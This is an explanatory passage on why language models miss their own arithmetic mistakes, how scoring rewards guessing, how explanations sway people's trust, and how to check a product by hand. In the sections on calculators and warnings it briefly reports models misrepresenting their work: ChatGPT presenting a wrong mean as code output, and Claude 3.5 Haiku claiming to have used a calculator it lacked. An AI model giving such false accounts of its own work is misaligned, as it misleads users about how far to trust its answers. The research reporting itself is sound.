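In that study, the user supplied the solution that contained the mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models handle a mistake in a user's message and the same mistake in their own reply. He tested 14 open non-reasoning models on three sets of errors: trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3; GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake; and solutions with real mistakes made by a language model.

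The table gives the average share of cases in which the models went on to reach the right answer. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake in the model's own reply.

| Source of the mistake | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K solutions (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
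| Real model mistakes (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models could correct most of these mistakes, but they often didn't when the mistakes were in their own reply, much like GPT-4 with its false factors. Tsui calls the gap a self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer for 65.2% of the GSM8K mistakes when they came from the user, but for only 1.9% when they were in its own reply. Its blind spot, the proportional drop between those two rates, is 1 − 0.019 ÷ 0.652, or 97%. A value of 0 would mean that the mistake's location made no difference. The average blind spot over all models and error sets was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%.

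Two commercial models also had the blind spot, which averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet corrected 99.7% of trivial mistakes when they were in a user's message but only 42.7% when they were in its own reply. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

### What causes the gap

Part of the blind spot may arise because a model can end its reply right after its own mistake, as Llama-3.1-8B often did in Yang and Jia's experiments. If the user makes the mistake instead, for example by stating that 1 + 1 = 3, the model has to write a new reply. Adding "Wait" after the model's own mistake also forces it to continue. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it falls in the conversation.

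He did find a difference in the activations that affects correction. He averaged the activations at the last token of the mistake in each setting and subtracted one average from the other, much as Yang and Jia did to build their steering direction. Subtracting three times this difference in layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on GSM8K mistakes in its own reply from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left the accuracy at 1.9%. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4%.

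"Wait" barely moves the activations in this direction, so it must work some other way. Tsui suggests that the models learned from ordinary text that writers tend to reconsider a problem after such words.

He traces the blind spot to chatbots' training examples. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, at least half of the replies contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median reply contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so they probably taught the model a habit of correcting itself rather than better arithmetic.

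The 76% slightly overstates the improvement. On the GSM8K mistakes, the extra training raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 36.3% when the mistakes were in its own reply, but lowered it from 65.2% to 55.6% when they came from the user. Because the measure is a ratio, that drop also makes the measured blind spot smaller.

None of this fully explains why a model overlooks a mistake it has just written. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work on self-correction does not formally explain why writing a token makes an error in it harder to detect.

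### Mistakes the models made themselves

Tsui put the mistakes into the replies, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. He also collected real mistakes that 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistake as if the user had written it. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

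The blind spot is large for mistakes that a model could recognise, but most of the mistakes these models make may be ones they couldn't recognise. A model that can't solve a problem often can't correct a wrong solution to it, whoever wrote it. The low figure doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but doesn't use it.

A prompt to reconsider could also make a model abandon a correct answer. Tsui's results don't show how often "Wait" would do this, because all the replies in his tests contained a mistake. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models often changed correct answers to wrong ones when they tried to correct themselves without outside information, according to von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*.

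### Self-correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. The Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison because each can run with reasoning on or off. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer after a mistake in its own reply, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with "Wait" | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
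| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

With reasoning off, even the 235-billion-parameter model left most of the mistakes uncorrected. Turning reasoning on helped far more than using a larger model, and adding the word "Wait" helped nearly as much as turning reasoning on.

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether reasoning models can recover from a disruption partway through their own chain of thought. They used nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine models had solved. At one of five points in each chain, they inserted a false step, a false mathematical fact or some other disruption, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and had the model continue from there eight times. They counted a recovery if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right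 answer.

The models recovered in most cases, and the smallest did worst. In one comparison, with the changes made 30% of the way through, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered 65.3% of the time, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version 94.0%, and QwQ-32B 99.3%. QwQ recovered 97.1% of the time when it continued a chain that the smallest model had begun, while the smallest model recovered 67.1% of the time when it continued one of QwQ's chains. Recovery therefore depended mostly on which model continued the chain.

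After a disturbance, the models often wrote a sentence expressing doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply just after most of the disturbances. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in a more confident style without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt afterwards and got more final answers wrong. Recovering from a false step made the chain 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models.

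These results may be too favourable to the models. Another model wrote the false steps, and the change of style may have made them easier to notice. When the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, one model still wrote "Wait" before accepting it. The researchers also excluded every problem that any of the models had failed to solve, so the results give little evidence about mistakes on problems beyond the models' ability.

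The same study compared how well models find the first wrong step in someone else's multistep arithmetic. GPT-4 found it 44% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 91% of the time. Reasoning training doesn't account for all of this difference, since o3 is also a newer model. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored nearly the same, at 76.4% and 76.0%.

Reasoning models correct their own unaltered mistakes less often than these tests might suggest. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked at what eight reasoning models wrote after they first reached a possible answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% of these reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the accuracy of the final answer closely followed that of the first. The percentage would be low anyway if most first answers were right, and it excludes mistakes the models corrected before reaching an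 answer. The models also reflected more on the easier problems, where they had less to correct.

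## How far to trust an instant calculation

Small models rarely correct the wrong numbers they write, so the person who asked has to do much of the checking. Suppose someone needs the cost of 47 tickets at €86 each and types 47 × 86 into a chatbot's fast mode. The chatbot replies with a number, perhaps followed by a few lines of explanation. The person then has to decide whether to rely on that number, often without knowing how the chatbot got it.

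### Accuracy by type of calculation

How far to trust an instant calculation depends heavily on the operation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares models that reason at length with models that reason little or not at all.

| Task | Little or no reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing and sorting numbers | Almost all models perfect | Almost all models perfect |
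| Addition and averages | Excellent | Excellent |
| Multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations | Very poor, with no non-reasoning model above 60% | Better |

The 60% score is based on the size of the percentage error, not the share of answers that were right. The models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, which suggests that many of the numbers were longer than those on a shopping bill. Llama-3-8B got more than 90% of multiplications with answers up to 999 right without any working. An instant multiplication may therefore be fairly reliable for small numbers and much less so for long ones.

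*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that leading models still routinely fail at comparing two numbers, adding large whole numbers, and working with fractions or scientific notation. This conflicts with the near-perfect comparisons in the table. The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict, since chatbots that got 9.9 and 9.11 the wrong way round could get them right when they compared the digits first. A survey also combines results from many models and tests, so it is better evidence that these mistakes occur than of how often a current chatbot makes them.

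Neither source measures the mixture of percentages, unit conversions and loan payments that people bring to a chatbot's fast mode, and there is little independent evidence on that. How large an error matters also depends on the use. If a model answers 3942 for 47 × 86, the result is close enough for a rough budget but would leave an invoice €100 short. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test of tax returns built by Column Tax, a company with its own tax calculation software, counts a return as correct only if every line matches exactly, because the US tax authority expects that. It separately counts returns in which every line is within $5, which shows how much the permitted error can affect a score.

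### Signs of reasoning or a calculator

A user can often see that a model has reasoned, but not the exact text of its reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of the reasoning. If there is no summary, the model may have answered at once, or the app may have hidden the reasoning.

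It can be harder to tell whether the chatbot used a calculator, because the digits look the same whether a tool computed them or the model wrote them as ordinary text. Some apps let the user open the code that ran, which is good evidence. A chatbot's mention of code is much weaker evidence. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a conversation in which a student wanted the mean of some scores. ChatGPT wrote that running its code would give 11, and formatted the number like a program's output. When the student asked if the answer should be 12.167, ChatGPT apologised and agreed. Correct code would have printed 12.167, so the 11 probably didn't come from a program.

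Asking the model how it got a number doesn't show whether the number can be trusted, because the explanation may be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, claimed to have used a calculator for a cosine when it had no access to one.

### Why a wrong answer comes without a warning

A chatbot doesn't show how probable its answer was, so an answer with a probability of 40% looks the same as one with 99%. The model could add that it isn't sure, but it often doesn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), attributes this largely to how developers test their models.

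They trace the errors themselves to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Writing a correct statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is correct. Kalai and colleagues imagine a set of statements that is half true and half false, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. They then prove, leaving out some terms that are usually small, that

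error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when judging

where the sign means "at least roughly". A model whose probabilities can't separate 4042 from wrong answers such as 3942 will therefore write some of the wrong ones.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. If a model has a 30% chance of getting 47 × 86 right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so developers who try to raise these scores will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though it may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains false statements.

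As a remedy, they propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points for answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model that is right 30% of the time would lose 6 points on average by guessing. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula makes it 3.)

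New scoring rules would help only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right, which it often partly can. Before the last stage of training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched its accuracy, though they matched less well afterward. But when small models answered factual questions wrongly, their activations mostly resembled those that follow a correct answer, which would give a model no basis for declining to answer.

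The argument also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from incentives and how much from inability. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but analyse the training objective without separating the two by experiment. One of their examples shows why this matters for arithmetic. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give just the number if it knew. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one D.

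DeepSeek-V3 could have declined to answer, so the letter-counting example fits a habit of guessing. But declining wouldn't have made the model able to count the letters. Someone who asks for 47 × 86 wants the product, so an uncertain model is most useful if it works it out. Ordinary scoring also rewards this, because working through a problem raises accuracy. The incentive to guess is strongest when the model can't work through the problem, as in an instant answer.

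Human ratings can reward confidence, as test scores do. Developers train models on people's ratings of their replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model could therefore still learn to sound certain even if developers reformed every test.

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can avoid false statements on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system with a calculator and a list of stored answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Such a system would be much less useful than a chatbot but reliable at arithmetic.

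### Explanations and people's trust in wrong answers

An explanation might help a user spot a mistake, or it might make the mistake more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o academic multiple-choice and trivia questions. After getting each answer, they prompted the model to explain it. The study's 301 participants read the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

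People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC between 0.59 and 0.60 (0.5 is chance). The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations didn't convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length and tone of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants' confidence fell when the model wrote that it wasn't sure. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's probability, people's judgements improved considerably.

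Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared chatbot replies that had an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions each, along with replies from an invented chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

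Palod and colleagues used problems closer to calculation, taken from the mathematics, physics and chemistry in an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, in one of five formats.

| Study | Reply shown | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
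|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | With explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| | With the full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | With a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

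In both studies, an explanation made people accept more answers of either kind. The increase was larger for right answers (11 and 14 points) than for wrong ones (5 and 4 points). The increases for wrong answers are small enough to be chance when taken alone, especially in the exam study, which had only 25 people per format. (Theta's wrong answers were more popular than its right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

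Palod and colleagues' results support the conclusion that an explanation written afterwards makes people more willing to accept an answer, including a wrong one. They go further and conclude that such explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer, compared with 43.9% when they also saw an explanation.

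Explanations also made people less likely to keep checking. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65.3% of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

People also seem to take these explanations as accounts of how the model got its answer. In the exam study, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the explanations after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. Participants still rated them helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek-R1's own written reasoning.

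A contradiction inside an explanation can make people more cautious. One of Theta's wrong replies included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

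Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Critical or Compliant?*, in which 800 people read a model's reasoning about moral situations. The readers noticed contradictions 69% of the time but missing steps only 39% of the time, and they noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident. The false bakery explanation contains no contradiction that a reader could notice.

When the chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) was wrong, participants who trusted it more were less likely to find the right answer, and those who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people to be sceptical would help.

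None of these experiments used simple sums. Someone who can multiply and checks the answer doesn't depend on the explanation the way someone facing an unfamiliar physics problem does.

### Checking 47 × 86 by hand

Suppose the chatbot answers 3942 for 47 × 86, and the person asking doesn't know that the correct product is 4042. The answer must end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, and it must lie between 40 × 80 = 3200 and 50 × 90 = 4500. 3942 passes both checks. Neither check helps when the error is in the middle digits, as it usually was in the small models trained to multiply.

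An old method called casting out nines does catch this error. It reduces a number to one digit by repeatedly adding up the digits, counting 9 as 0.

- 47 gives 4 + 7 = 11, then 1 + 1 = 2.
- 86 gives 8 + 6 = 14, then 1 + 4 = 5.
- 2 × 5 = 10, which gives 1, so the answer should also give 1.
- 3942 gives 3 + 9 + 4 + 2 = 18, then 1 + 8 = 9, which counts as 0.

The results differ, so 3942 is wrong. The method works because 10, 100 and 1000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. Since 47 leaves a remainder of 2 and 86 leaves 5, their product must leave the same remainder as 2 × 5 = 10, which is 1.

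The check always catches an answer that is exactly 10, 100 or 1000 too high or too low, but it can't catch digits in the wrong order. For example, 4402 has the same digits as the correct answer, 4042, so it also gives 1. It ends in 2 and lies between 3200 and 4500, so it passes all three checks even though it is 360 too high.

A wrong answer passes both the last-digit check and casting out nines whenever it differs from the right one by a multiple of 90. There are 14 such wrong answers between 3200 and 4500, from 3232 to 4492. A closer estimate rules out some of them, including 4402, because 47 × 86 must be less than 50 × 86 = 4300.

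Casting out elevens also catches the error in 4402. The method starts with the rightmost digit, alternately subtracts and adds the remaining digits, and takes the remainder after division by 11. For 47, 7 − 4 = 3. For 86, 6 − 8 = −2, and adding 11 makes it 9. The product 3 × 9 = 27 leaves a remainder of 5, so the correct answer must too. The answer 4402 fails because 2 − 0 + 4 − 4 = 2, while 4042 passes because it gives −6, which becomes 5 when 11 is added. An answer that passes the last-digit, nines and elevens checks can be wrong only by a multiple of 990. The only number between 3200 and 4500 that passes all three is 4042, so the checks and the range together prove that it is the answer.

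By that point a calculator would have been quicker. Casting out nines is more useful for testing a step in a written explanation. In the bakery problem, 17 and 24 leave remainders of 8 and 6 when divided by 9. The product of those remainders, 48, leaves a remainder of 3, but the false product 396 leaves 0. The method needs exact results, so it doesn't work on a rounded figure such as a monthly loan payment.

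### What each remedy can catch

A user who doubts an instant answer can also ask the chatbot to redo the calculation using another method. Each method addresses a different source of error.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Working before the answer | Errors from doing too much in one forward pass | A wrong step that the model copies into its answer |
| A new conversation | False claims written to support an earlier answer | A mistake the model makes whenever it meets the question |
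| Several separate attempts | Answers that vary from one attempt to the next | A wrong answer that keeps coming back |
| A reasoning mode | Most long calculations, and many slips along the way | A misread question |
| Code or a calculator | Nearly all errors of arithmetic | Wrong numbers or a wrong formula |

Asking the model to work through the calculation first takes little effort and made a large difference in the answer-first experiments, but the request has to come before the model answers.

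Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answer from the model's input, as in the test of GPT-4's false factors. This is most useful for checking a single step, such as whether 17 × 24 is 396, because a smaller question is easier to answer in one pass. A model that is bad at multiplication may still mark the false step as correct.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether its answer is stable. Suppose the correct answer is 4042. If the model writes 4042 in 40% of attempts and many different numbers in the rest, the most common answer will probably be right. If it writes 3942 in 60% of attempts, more attempts will only make the wrong answer look more certain. DeepSeek-V3 tried to count the Ds ten times and never got the right number.

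Challenging the chatbot doesn't reliably help either. In a small preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then repeat them with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why the answer might be wrong. The participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Asking for arguments on both sides may be more useful, since Palod and colleagues' participants accepted the fewest wrong answers in that format. But they had to weigh the arguments themselves, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

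In a reasoning mode, the model writes out its working and is more likely to detect an error. This takes longer, and for a single multiplication, a calculator or short program is more direct. Either one gives the exact product as long as the model enters the right numbers and copies the result correctly.

According to *AgentMD*, a system that chose and ran medical calculators predicted risks with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model, and the gap reflects knowledge of the formulas as well as arithmetic.

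Models also have difficulty choosing the right calculator. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions about 35 medical calculators. The best model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, got 66.0% right on a set of 100 questions, while two people averaged 79.5%. Almost half of the best models' errors came from misunderstanding the question, which a calculator would not correct.

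The same thing happened with a puzzle in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study. Sue puts one grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each square after that, and the question is how many grains go on the last square. With n squares, the answer is 2ⁿ⁻¹. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, so its answer would have been wrong even if a calculator had computed the power. One participant at first accepted the answer and found the mistake only after checking sources.

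Models can make the same kind of mistake on everyday questions. Suppose a price of €60 includes 20% tax and someone asks how much of it is tax. A model that multiplies 60 by 0.2 will get €12. But the 20% applies to the price before tax, which is 60 ÷ 1.2 = €50, so the tax is €10. Rechecking the multiplication wouldn't reveal the mistake, but putting the answer back into the question would. If the tax were €12, the price before tax would be €48, and adding 20% to that gives €57.60, not €60.
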